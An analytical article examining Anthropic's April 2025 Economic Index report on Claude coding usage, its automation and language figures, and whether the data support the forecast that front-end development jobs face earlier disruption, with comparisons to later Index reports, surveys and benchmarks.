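# Anthropic's April 2025 report on AI coding and the exposure of front-end development

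## What the April 2025 report counted and what it found

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets about how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic (2025) launched the series in February 2025 to track AI's effects on jobs and the economy over time. It draws on records of real conversations with Claude rather than on surveys or forecasts. In the first release, 37.2% of the conversations involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which include software development and employ only 3.4% of American workers.

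On 28 April 2025, Anthropic (2025) published an Index report on software development alone, based on 500,000 coding interactions. Much of the use involved web languages and work on user interfaces. The company's coding agent mostly carried out tasks itself instead of working through them with the user. Because interface work was common, Anthropic speculated that jobs making simple apps and interfaces might face disruption earlier than purely back-end jobs.

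Front-end development means building the part of a website or app that users see and operate. The main languages are HTML, which structures a page; CSS, which styles it; and JavaScript, which makes it respond to clicks and typing. TypeScript is a variant of JavaScript with extra error checking. Back-end development means building the logic, databases and infrastructure that run behind the app, and many programmers do both kinds of work. In an online shop, the product page and the "add to basket" button are front-end work, while the stock database and the code that processes a payment are back-end work.

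The interactions came from two Anthropic products, Claude.ai and Claude Code. Claude.ai is a general chat product, where a programmer typically describes a problem, reads the reply and copies any useful code into a project. Claude Code is a coding agent that works inside the project over many steps. When it launched on 24 February 2025, it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and use command-line tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.

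### One week in April

All the conversations date from 6 to 13 April 2025. For privacy reasons, Anthropic analyses data only within a limited retention window. It warned that a single week could miss cycles in software work, such as release schedules. For example, a team that builds screens one week and fixes its database the next would look different depending on which week was sampled.

The initial sample was half Claude.ai and half Claude Code. People also use Claude.ai for things other than coding, so the researchers had Claude pick out the chats about coding. This shrank the Claude.ai half by an amount Anthropic did not publish, so the researchers reweighted the results to count both products equally.

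The reweighting affects how to read every combined figure in the report. A combined share is simply the average of the two products' shares:

$$\text{combined share} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share on Claude.ai}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share on Claude Code})$$

A language that appeared in 40% of coding chats on Claude.ai and 20% of Claude Code sessions would come out at 30% in the combined figures, however many coding conversations each product handled that week. The combined figures therefore give equal weight to a mass-market chat product and a new tool for programmers, and don't show the make-up of all coding with Claude.

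The sample also leaves out much professional use. On Claude.ai, it covers only the Free and Pro plans, not the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy. It omits companies that build Claude into their own software through the API, the interface programs use to call the model. It includes Claude Code sessions only if they ran through Anthropic's own API, although developers could also run the tool through outside cloud providers.

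### How Claude labelled the conversations

Anthropic used Clio, an analysis tool that has Claude read the conversations, because half a million are too many for people to read and reading them would intrude on users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that Claude first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the topic is, and leaves out private details. The tool can then turn those answers into numerical vectors, group those that are close together, and have Claude write a title for each group. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude then removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

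Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort chats by subject, but weaker evidence that it can sort long agent sessions, since the test predates Claude Code.

For the software report, Anthropic used the tool both to identify what a conversation was about and to decide how the user was working with Claude. The scheme for the second job comes from the Index's founding paper. There Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, define five patterns. Two count as automation, meaning that Claude performs the task itself:

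- **Directive.** The user hands over a whole task with minimal further interaction, for example by asking Claude to convert a page of technical documentation into another format.
- **Feedback Loop.** Claude does the task while the user returns errors or results to it. A user pastes in a Python script that crashes, tries Claude's fix, and comes back with the next error message.

The other three count as augmentation, meaning that Claude works with the user:

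- **Task Iteration.** The two refine something together. A user asks for a landing page, likes the layout, then asks for a shorter headline and a different menu. Handa and colleagues found that front-end work often took this form.
- **Learning.** The user wants to understand something, such as why a CSS rule has no effect on a page.
- **Validation.** The user has already done the work and wants it checked. One of the paper's examples is a database query for finding duplicate customers.

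Feedback Loop and Task Iteration both involve many rounds of messages, but they differ slightly in what the user contributes. In a Feedback Loop, the user reports what the computer did, as in "now I get a different error", and the conversation counts as automation. In Task Iteration, the user judges the result, as in "make the button bigger", and the conversation counts as augmentation.

Handa and colleagues also published their instruction to the model, which was to give each conversation one label, choosing the most frequent pattern if several appeared and "None" if it was unsure. A long session in which the user delegates one feature and then argues over the design of another therefore gets a single label. The resulting percentages are shares of conversations, not of the code Claude wrote or the hours of work it did, so a request for one button counts as much as a request for a whole app.

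Human raters checked 150 of the labels for the founding paper and judged 90.7% to be the best choice. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The chats came from Claude.ai users who had chosen to submit feedback. None came from Claude Code, which did not yet exist when the paper's data were collected, and Anthropic published no equivalent check for agent sessions.

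### How much of the work was automation

The gap between the products was large.

| Share of coding conversations | Claude Code | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback Loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
| All automation | 79% | 49% |
| All augmentation | 21% | 51% |

Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between the two products. Even if 9.3% of conversations on each product had the wrong label, every error confused automation with augmentation, and the errors ran in opposite directions on the two products, the gap would still be about 11 points. This assumes that Claude labels agent sessions about as well as it labels chats.

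The 49% for Claude.ai also fits the Index's March 2025 report, in which Anthropic (2025) found that computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai split roughly evenly between automation and augmentation.

The 79% of Claude Code conversations classed as automation include many that Claude did not complete alone. Feedback Loop conversations make up 45% of these, and in all of them a person stayed involved, if only to paste error messages back. Only the Directive conversations, 43.8% of all Claude Code conversations, could be described as a user handing over a task and leaving.

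Feedback Loops account for a similar share of automation on both products, 45% on Claude Code and 44% on Claude.ai. People using Claude Code delegated more often, but when they delegated, they stayed involved about as often as people using Claude.ai.

Anthropic acknowledged that agents blur the boundary between automation and augmentation, and that a Feedback Loop differs from traditional automation because it needs supervision. The same work can also get a different label depending on the tool. Claude Code can run a test and repair the code if it fails, without any message from the user, so the session may well count as Directive. On Claude.ai, the user might have to run the same test and paste in the failure, which makes the conversation a Feedback Loop.

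The data also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. A programmer may take code from a Directive conversation and rewrite half of it. Handa and colleagues noted that edits outside the chat could make the true share of augmentation higher than their figures suggest. The April data don't show whether the code was any good or saved anyone time, either.

Anthropic had released Claude Code as a "limited research preview" less than six weeks before the April 2025 sample began. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic warned that its data probably capture early adopters, who may be more experienced or adventurous than most developers. People who seek out a new agent presumably also have tasks they want to delegate. The comparison with Claude.ai therefore mixes the effect of the tool with the habits of the people who chose it, and the published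 figures don't separate the two.

An appendix compares software conversations with all others on Claude.ai. Feedback Loops, which keep the user involved, were 18.3 percentage points more common in software. Directive conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task with little further involvement, were 11.2 points less common. Automation was therefore about seven points more common in software, entirely because of Feedback Loops. This makes sense because code, unlike an essay, produces error messages. In the founding paper, too, the vast majority of Feedback Loop conversations concerned coding and debugging.

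### What people were building

JavaScript and TypeScript together accounted for 31% of queries across the two products, and HTML and CSS for another 28%. Python made up 14% and SQL, a database query language, 6%. Although Anthropic wrote that no single language dominated, the web languages together made up 59% of queries.

The HTML share is probably a little too high because Claude.ai can put its output into Artifacts, which are self-contained pieces of content for use outside the chat. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* includes single-page websites, dashboards and small interactive tools among its examples. Artifacts use HTML, so a user who asks for a mortgage calculator may receive a web page and add to the HTML count without caring about web development. Anthropic filtered out Artifacts unrelated to coding but kept the rest, and it described the inflation as slight.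 The inflation affects only the Claude.ai half of the sample. Because the two halves are weighted equally, every two points of inflation there would add one point to the combined share.

The Python and SQL figures are a poor measure of back-end work. Programmers use Python for both servers and data analysis, and Anthropic thought that much of the use of both languages was probably for data science. JavaScript is also ambiguous, since it can run on servers as well as in browsers. The language counts therefore don't cleanly separate front-end work from back-end work.

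The task labels are a more direct measure of front-end work than the language figures. "UI/UX Component Development", which covers the parts of a user interface and the experience of using them, made up 12% of conversations, and "Web & Mobile App Development" made up 8%. Both were among the five most common tasks. Together they made up 20%, about a third of the 59% for web languages.

The two totals measure different things. A conversation about fixing a slow checkout page counts as JavaScript by language, but by task it probably counts as "Debug and Performance Optimization", another common category. Some interface work must therefore fall outside the 20%. Some back-end work must fall inside it, because building a whole web app usually involves a server and a database. The report gives no single figure for front-end development, and its published figures support only a rough estimate of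 around a fifth of conversations, perhaps considerably more.

Web work was already popular on Claude.ai before April 2025. Tamkin and colleagues found in 2024 that web and mobile application development made up over 10% of a million conversations on all topics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model at the time of the April report, may have reinforced this tendency. When Anthropic released it alongside Claude Code, it advertised particularly strong improvements in front-end web development, a claim likely to attract people who wanted to build websites.

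Many developers also use other AI tools, and Anthropic could not see that use. Someone who builds an interface with Claude and writes the server code with a competitor's product appears in the data only as a front-end user. The shares describe what people used Claude for, which may differ from what they use AI for in general.

Nobody outside Anthropic can rework these numbers, for instance to calculate the automation rate for interface work, which is missing from the report. By spring 2026, the dataset page where Anthropic (2025) collects the Index's public files had releases from February, March and September 2025 and from January and March 2026, but none for the April software report.

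### Who the users seemed to be

Anthropic also had Claude guess what kind of project each conversation served, such as a startup's product or a student's coursework. Claude had only limited context for these guesses, and Anthropic called the results more preliminary than the others. Claude declined to guess for 5% of Claude.ai conversations and 2% of Claude Code conversations. The researchers dropped those cases and rescaled the results for the rest.

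Students, academics, people building personal projects and people following tutorials accounted for about half of the interactions across both products. So much of the coding in the sample was not paid work, and the published language and task shares combine it with professional work.

Startup work accounted for 32.9% of Claude Code conversations, the largest share that Anthropic singled out. The report gives two different figures for enterprises, meaning large established companies. Its opening summary puts enterprise work at 13% of Claude Code conversations, while the body puts it at 23.8%, slightly below the 25.9% on Claude.ai. The discrepancy affects how strongly the data support the claim that enterprises were lagging behind. The startup share is about 2.5 times the enterprise share if the summary is right, but less than 1.5 times if the body is.

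The body's number looks more reliable because it has a decimal place and a corresponding figure for Claude.ai. Anthropic did not explain the 13%. One guess is that someone copied the startup share of Claude.ai conversations into the wrong place. The body puts the startup share on Claude Code "nearly 20%" above that on Claude.ai. If that means percentage points, the Claude.ai share was about 13%.

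Even the gap between 23.8% for Claude Code and 25.9% for Claude.ai is uncertain. Anthropic noted that the Claude.ai figure is probably too low, because the sample omits the Team and Enterprise plans, where much enterprise use happens. Counting those plans would widen the gap and strengthen the case that enterprises were slower to adopt the agent. But the sample also omits Claude Code sessions run through outside cloud providers. If large companies favoured that route, the Claude Code figure is also too low, and the gap could shrink or disappear.

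## Whether the usage data show that front-end jobs are exposed first

In the body of its April 2025 report, Anthropic used the word "speculatively" to introduce its forecast that jobs centred on simple applications and user interfaces "might face earlier disruption" if vibe coding became more mainstream. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and leaving AI to implement it. Anthropic was less cautious in the summary at the top of the report, where it wrote that such jobs "may" face disruption sooner than purely back-end ones, without the word "speculatively" or the condition about vibe coding.

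Anthropic didn't define disruption, which could mean fewer jobs, lower pay or just different tasks. In its next sentence, it suggested that these developers might move to higher-level design and user-experience work as AI takes over building and styling components, which points towards different tasks.

Some of the press coverage dropped the hedges. RTInsights' *Report Shows AI Driving Automation in Software Development* went through the automation rates and the language shares, and took the latter as support for the idea that user-facing work is already "among the most disrupted by AI tools". That reading joins two separate findings into one argument:

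1. Much of what people build with AI is user-facing software.
2. Coding agents automate more of the work than chatbots do.
3. So jobs making user-facing software will face disruption sooner than back-end jobs.

The first two statements are well supported for people who used Claude in April 2025. The third doesn't follow from them, because the data don't show whether agents automate front-end work more than back-end work, whether people use AI unusually often for front-end work, or how any of this use affects jobs.

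The condition about vibe coding, at least, looks much closer to true than it did in 2025. *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the code-hosting site GitHub, described record activity as developers build with agents. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, agents started over 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that other people can review before accepting. Not all of this is vibe coding, since an experienced engineer may give the agent detailed instructions and check every line it writes.

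### The missing automation rate for front-end work

Anthropic published automation rates for each product but not for each language or task. The published figures put only very wide limits on the front-end automation rate.

Because the report weights the two products equally, the combined automation rate is the average of 79% and 49%, or 64%. Suppose that the 59% of queries in web languages were all front-end work and the other 41% were all back-end work. If $a_F$ and $a_B$ are the automation rates for the two kinds of work, then:

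$$0.59\,a_F + 0.41\,a_B = 0.64$$

Many pairs of rates satisfy this equation. The top and bottom rows of this table show the extremes, and the middle row shows the case with no difference.

| Front-end automation rate | Back-end automation rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 39% | 100% |

The published totals could be the same whether people hand over all their front-end work to AI or all their back-end work.

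The calculation also makes some generous assumptions. It assigns each conversation a single language, although a request for a web page often involves HTML, CSS and JavaScript. It treats everything outside the web languages as back-end work, although much of the Python and SQL was probably data science. And it counts all JavaScript and TypeScript as front-end, although both also commonly run on servers, usually through a program called Node.js. In its annual developer survey, Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 29.7% of respondents to a question on web technologies wanted to work with Node.js in the following year, almost as many as the 30.7% who chose React, a popular library for building interfaces.

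Relaxing the assumptions widens the limits further. If 10 of the 31 percentage points for JavaScript and TypeScript were server code, the front-end share would be 49%, and its automation rate could be as low as 27%. If front-end work was only the 20% of conversations that Anthropic labelled as interface or app development, its automation rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Even a published automation rate for each language could be misleading, because people may use Claude.ai and Claude Code for different kinds of work. Suppose that web languages made up 70% of coding chats on Claude.ai and 48% of Claude Code sessions, which averages to 59%. Suppose also that, within each product, people automated front-end and back-end work equally often. The combined automation rate would then be 61% for front-end work and 68% for back-end work, because a larger share of the front-end work took place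 on Claude.ai. A fair comparison would need rates for each kind of work within each product.

The little direct evidence from before April 2025 suggests that front-end jobs are not exposed first, since Handa and colleagues found that front-end work often took the form of Task Iteration, a kind of augmentation. But they studied only chats, so their finding doesn't show how people used the coding agent. Anthropic did not begin labelling what each conversation produced until its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

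### How common web languages are anyway

A large share of AI conversations about web languages would be unremarkable if web languages made up a similar share of all programming. To show that people use AI disproportionately for front-end work, one would need this ratio to be above 1:

$$\frac{\text{front-end share of AI coding conversations}}{\text{front-end share of all coding work}}$$

If front-end work made up 59% of conversations and 40% of all coding work, the ratio of the first share to the second would be about 1.5. If it made up 60% of all coding work, the ratio would be just under 1, and AI use would reflect the work programmers already do. Anthropic reported roughly what share of conversations involved front-end work, but not what share of all coding work it makes up.

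Surveys of programmers seem like a way to fill the gap. Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). The language figures come from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

| Language | Claude coding queries, April 2025 | Survey respondents using it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 31% (with TypeScript) | 62% |
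| HTML and CSS | 28% | 58% |
| Python | 14% | 58% |
| SQL | 6% | 58% |

The survey and Claude percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Claude users work with JavaScript half as much as other programmers do. The survey percentages count people, who can each choose several languages, so these four rows alone add up to 236%. The Claude percentages are shares of a fixed total of queries. If ten programmers all used both JavaScript and Python, a survey would report 100% for each language, whether JavaScript took up a tenth of their time or nine tenths. The 2025 survey question covered languages in which people had done "extensive development work", which excludes casual use but doesn't measure hours.

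Comparing languages within each column is a bit more informative. HTML and CSS were twice as common as Python in the Claude data but only as common as Python in the survey, which hints that people took web work to Claude unusually often. The difference could also arise because programmers who use HTML spend more of their time on it than Python users spend on Python, or because they split their work into more and smaller requests. The Artifacts feature also slightly inflated the HTML figure, and the survey came out about a year and a half after the Claude sample.

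Data from GitHub give a similar, weak hint. In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the site's most-used language, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports 2.63 million TypeScript contributors, only about 42,000 more than Python had, and its growth figures imply around 2.1 million for JavaScript. Together, TypeScript and JavaScript would have about 1.8 times as many contributors as Python if no one used both, but many people surely do, so the true ratio is lower. In the Claude data, the two languages had 2.2 times as many queries as Python, though GitHub, like the survey, counts people rather than work.

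To support a claim about jobs, the comparison should also count only paid work, in both the numerator and the denominator. The Claude sample included many learners, and beginners often start with simple web pages, so they may account for a good part of the HTML.

### From conversations to jobs

Even if people did use AI disproportionately for front-end work, the effect on front-end jobs would depend on who was using it and what they would have done otherwise. A student's practice website replaces nobody's paid work, but a bakery owner who builds a shop page with Claude may replace a freelancer, even though no professional developer took part in the conversation. Each counts as one conversation about web development in the April data.

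The April data also do not show what happened to the code. A developer who asks for four versions of a checkout page and throws them all away looks like a heavy user, but still has to build the page. An Index report published in January 2026 added estimates of how often Claude succeeded and whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use (Anthropic, 2026).

The forecast is also about which jobs will face disruption earlier. One week of data can't show a trend, and we can't tell from heavy use in April 2025 which jobs will change first. Front-end developers might have adopted AI quickly because it made them more productive, while employers kept hiring them.

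Cheaper software could increase the demand for front-end developers. Suppose a web page takes ten hours to build and clients order 100 pages, for a total of 1,000 hours of work. If AI halves the time per page, total hours rise only if orders more than double. At five hours per page, 150 pages would take 750 hours and 250 pages would take 1,250.

Earlier tools give some support to the optimistic case. Josh Comeau, who teaches front-end development, wrote *The end of frontend development* shortly after OpenAI showed GPT-4 turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. Comeau argued that people had expected WordPress, then Webflow and other "no code" tools, to make web developers redundant. By the time the essay appeared, local businesses such as bakeries and dentists had mostly stopped paying for custom sites, but web developers still had work.

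*What about the web developers?*, an essay on a developer's blog, makes a more detailed version of the argument. Site builders such as Wix took some work from freelancers who served very small businesses, but a growing business would still hire a developer to improve its site, and later a team to build a custom one. The essay predicts that AI site builders will likewise take some low-value contracts, but that non-developers using AI won't displace many web developers. It argues that the larger threat to developers is other developers who use AI to take on more contracts without hiring more staff.

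This history is only modest evidence about coding agents. WordPress made standard sites cheap but left custom work to people, and agents can do much of that work too. The essay's prediction that developers will handle more contracts with the same staff also implies fewer jobs unless demand grows enough to compensate.

People who sell AI coding tools have a stake in these forecasts. LeadDev quotes Fabian Hedin, a co-founder of the AI app builder Lovable, who expects AI to increase demand for front-end developers because people will be able to start software companies quickly. His company benefits if developers see its product as an opportunity rather than a threat. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it also advertises the agent's abilities when it forecasts that AI will soon transform interface work. Anthropic published a long list of limitations, which counts in its favour, but its commercial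 interest is a good reason to look for outside evidence.

### The case from cheap mistakes

The best argument for the forecast, which doesn't rely on usage shares, is that many front-end mistakes are easy to see and undo. People may therefore be more willing to let an agent work on an interface without close supervision. If a button comes out the wrong size, someone notices and restores the old version, but a company may permanently lose records if an agent damages its customer database.

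Nolan Lawson, a developer who wrote about browser performance for years and once worked on a browser performance team, makes this case from experience in *The asteroid currently hitting frontend web development* (2026). For a database migration, which changes how a system stores its data, Lawson would want several rounds of AI code review, a careful human reading and a trial run on a test copy. Skipping those checks for an agent-written React component is typically much less risky. Lawson also considers front-end code more "ephemeral and replaceable" than other code, so expects many people to let agents write it unsupervised.

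Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey is consistent with this. In it, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, another 16% trust it only for low-risk work, and just 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Among developers who use AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which is closer to back-end work than to front-end work. But the survey didn't compare interface code with ordinary server code, so it supports the mechanism more than the conclusion that front-end jobs are exposed first.

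A commenter on Lawson's post argued the opposite, reasoning that back-end code takes in data and returns data, so its results are predictable, while an interface has to work on many screen sizes and look right to people. Lawson partly agreed about small pieces of code, but replied that large back-end systems have many more ways to fail catastrophically and that their faults are much more likely to wake an engineer at 2am.

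An agent can test whether a calculated invoice matches the correct total, then fix its own error without help. It is harder to test automatically whether a page looks right, so a person often has to look at it and ask for changes. People are more willing to delegate front-end work because mistakes there do less harm, but the need for human judgement could keep them in the conversation, as in Task Iteration.

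Some front-end mistakes are also hard to see. A menu can look right but be unusable for a blind person with a screen reader. A page that loads quickly on a developer's laptop may be slow on an old phone. A comment box with a security flaw may work normally until an attacker uses it to steal other visitors' login details, and restoring the old code won't undo the theft. Lawson acknowledges that agents can get accessibility wrong or create an endless loop that blocks users, and expects some AI-built sites to be slow and "riddled with security holes". The blog post *AI is just the latest frontend killer*, by a front-end engineer, argues that speed, inclusive design and strange bugs still require skilled people.

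Hidden faults weaken the claim that front-end work is safe to delegate, but they are weaker evidence that front-end jobs are secure, because a client who can't see a fault may not pay anyone to prevent it. Agents are also getting better at finding such faults. Lawson asked Claude a question about slow page styling that often tripped up experienced developers, and found the answer "perfectly admirable". Lawson now expects to hand many performance problems to Claude Code, but still sees a possible market for experts who repair AI-built sites, at least until agents can do that too.

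Lawson's argument works best for the simple applications and interfaces that Anthropic named. A small company's event page is easy to check and replace. A bank's payment form is also front-end work, but a mistake there could be very expensive. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect early disruption in simple interface work, but it doesn't show that front-end developers as a whole are more exposed than back-end developers.

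Lawson and Anthropic have similar views of where displaced developers might go. In a reply to the same reader, Lawson wrote that agents have poor taste and don't know how to think through the steps a user takes, and that moving towards design could be a good choice for many front-end developers. Neither Lawson nor Anthropic estimated how many design jobs there would be for them.

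## What later usage data show about delegating web work

Anthropic's April 2025 report gave no automation rate for front-end work. The nearest substitute is in the June 2026 Economic Index report, where Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself when making different kinds of output, including apps and websites. That report was the latest edition on Anthropic's Index page in mid-November 2026.

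### How much Claude decides when it builds a website

Anthropic sorted conversations by main output into more than 30 types, such as translations, reports and apps. It also rated Claude's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic introduced this measure in January 2026 and gets it by asking Claude questions about each transcript.

Apps and websites were among the outputs for which the AI had the most autonomy, along with games and presentations. It had the least for calculations, translations and simple questions and answers. This makes sense because the original text determines most of a translation, while someone who asks for a bakery website usually leaves the layout, colours and wording open.

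A high autonomy rating is different from a high automation rate because autonomy measures how many of the choices Claude makes, not whether it performs the task itself. The June report uses "translate this document" as its example of a Directive request, so translation counts as automation even though it involves very little autonomy. Conversely, Claude might choose a website's whole first design, but if the user then spends twenty messages changing it, the conversation could count as augmentation.

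The ratings also can't separate front-end from back-end work. A booking site with a customer database counts as a single app or website, though much of the work is back-end. Database queries are purely back-end, but a query is a small, precise request, so it probably leaves Claude fewer choices than a whole website does, however good Claude is at either.

The June report shows more clearly than the April one that people delegate more when they use an agent. Anthropic compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for general work. Autonomy was higher on Claude Code for 26 of the 31 output types. Across all conversations, it was higher by an average of 0.37 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. Roughly two thirds of that gap, or 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

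The gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points, but the pattern extends well beyond code. Blog posts and articles took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code. Agents seem to encourage people to delegate most kinds of work, so the pattern gives no particular reason to think that front-end work comes first.

Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When both groups used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. As in April 2025, people may also choose Claude Code for jobs they already want to hand over.

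Counting conversations understates how much of Claude's work goes into building apps. Among work-related chat and Cowork conversations, those about building apps used over three times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the median conversation. A typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median, so building an app took at least fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation.

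Users did not work less when Claude did more. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid group of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid group, and Claude wrote more in each turn. Anthropic thought this looked more like AI helping workers than displacing them.

Later usage data suggest that people do back-end work mostly for their jobs. The Claude Code topics that fell most at weekends included back-end architecture, API debugging and data storage, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and gaming rose most. On chat and Cowork, 82% of conversations that produced database queries were for work. If front-end use includes more hobby projects, its large share of conversations would overstate the exposure of front-end jobs. But Anthropic named only the topics that moved most, so front-end work may also have fallen by a smaller amount at weekends.

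### What people still decide in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and what code to write.

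On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. For an online order form, the user might decide that customers must choose a collection time and receive a confirmation email, while Claude decides how to lay out the form and what code sends the email.

A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude responded to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

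This suggests that jobs that mainly involve turning someone else's finished design into code are more exposed than jobs that involve deciding what to build. Some front-end and some back-end jobs are of the first kind, and the study doesn't separate the two.

The study also leaves out the most automated sessions. It excludes Claude Code running inside other companies' code editors or custom software, or in "headless" mode, where a single command starts the agent and nobody converses with it. Anthropic said such non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

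Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Part of the drop came from people using Claude Code more for writing and data analysis, which grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%. Among the other sessions, the share spent fixing code still fell from about 37% to 24%. Claude may have made fewer mistakes or fixed more of them before the user had to ask. Either would reduce the need for someone to stay with the agent and send error messages back to it.

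### Apps built by people who aren't developers

The same study is more directly relevant to simple apps, because it compares software workers with everyone else. Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as files and vocabulary. People in software-related occupations reached "verified success" in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Verified success means that Claude judged the user to have achieved the goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved changes to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

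Those rates look low mainly because the standard is strict. They were 89% and 88% when partial successes counted and hard evidence wasn't required. The strict measure may also miss many successful interfaces, since a user who likes a page can close the session without saying so.

Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people whom Claude rated intermediate or better. These figures are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

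Expertise here means knowing the particular task well, which need not include knowing how to program. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. By the same logic, a bakery owner who can specify how orders, collection times and refunds should work may get a useful ordering app, while one who only asks for "a nice website" is closer to a novice.

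This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's forecast about simple apps, since people may no longer need a developer to build small tools for their own field. But people outside software who use a coding agent are probably unusually keen on technology. They may also have brought easier projects, and the comparison between occupations doesn't adjust for difficulty. The measure of success can miss faults that the user doesn't notice.

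Arts, design and media workers were among the largest groups outside software, and their verified success rate was within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers. This complicates the suggestion that front-end developers could move into design, because some designers can now build interfaces themselves.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) approximated the situation of a non-developer. It tested AI models on 100 web apps described from a non-technical point of view, with up to five hours to build each one from scratch. A separate AI agent then clicked through the finished apps, trying tasks such as creating an account and publishing a post. On the 50 apps held back for the final test, 61.8% of these tasks worked in the apps built by GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of 16 models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.3-Codex.

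Models that opened their own apps in a browser while building them tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. Agents can therefore do some of the checking an interface needs, at least of whether buttons and forms work. Tran and colleagues let models choose their own styling and didn't grade it, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a client would like the page.

### Why the automation rates don't form a trend

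*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of business use through Anthropic's API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The 77% is close to the April figure for Claude Code, but the two measure different things. The API figure covers all kinds of work, including office administration, and often counts requests that a company's software sends to Claude without anyone typing them.

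The share of Claude.ai conversations labelled Directive rose from 27% in the first Index data, from around the start of 2025, to 39% in August. Some of the increase came from a change in the model that applied the labels. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%.

In the same report, the share of Claude.ai use that involved designing, building or maintaining websites grew by about two thirds, from 1.2% to 2.0%. The share for creating new code of all kinds more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%. Website work grew more slowly than code creation overall, though the categories overlap and programmers might describe the same job in several ways.

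Anthropic released data with this report that break down the types of collaboration by task. A researcher could use them to compare the automation rate for building websites with the rate for other work, such as databases. That would be a better test than any the April report allows, although a task such as "design, build, or maintain web sites" can still include server code.

By February 2026, much of the coding had moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled traffic. Anthropic reported that since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. It expected this shift to signal "more imminent transformation" of jobs involving these tasks, because people are generally less involved in API use.

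Yet automation "decreased sharply" in the API sample over the three months to February. This could reflect how Anthropic labelled the data rather than programmers taking work back from AI. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic labelled these as separate tasks. If an agent builds a page, runs a test and checks the result, the final call may be labelled Validation, a form of augmentation, even though the user delegated the whole job. For the April report, Anthropic labelled whole Claude Code sessions instead.

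In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude and less likely to give it Directive requests. This went against Anthropic's earlier hypothesis that experienced users would automate more.

The boundary between automation and augmentation may have moved, which matters especially for interface work. The June 2026 report gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a Feedback Loop, a form of automation, although the original scheme treated requests like this as Task Iteration, a form of augmentation. Asking for a bigger button could therefore count as augmentation in 2025 but as automation in 2026. A rise in front-end automation between the two years could come partly from this change in definition.

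### Tests of front-end and back-end coding

AI models scored higher on a recent front-end benchmark than on a back-end one, but the benchmarks set different problems and standards, so the gap may not mean that front-end work is easier for AI. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests only front-end development, models passed an average of 51.5% of applications, where a pass required every core task to work. In *BackendForge* (2026), which tests only back-end services, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 16 of 56 tasks, or 29%, under the stricter of two sets of tests.

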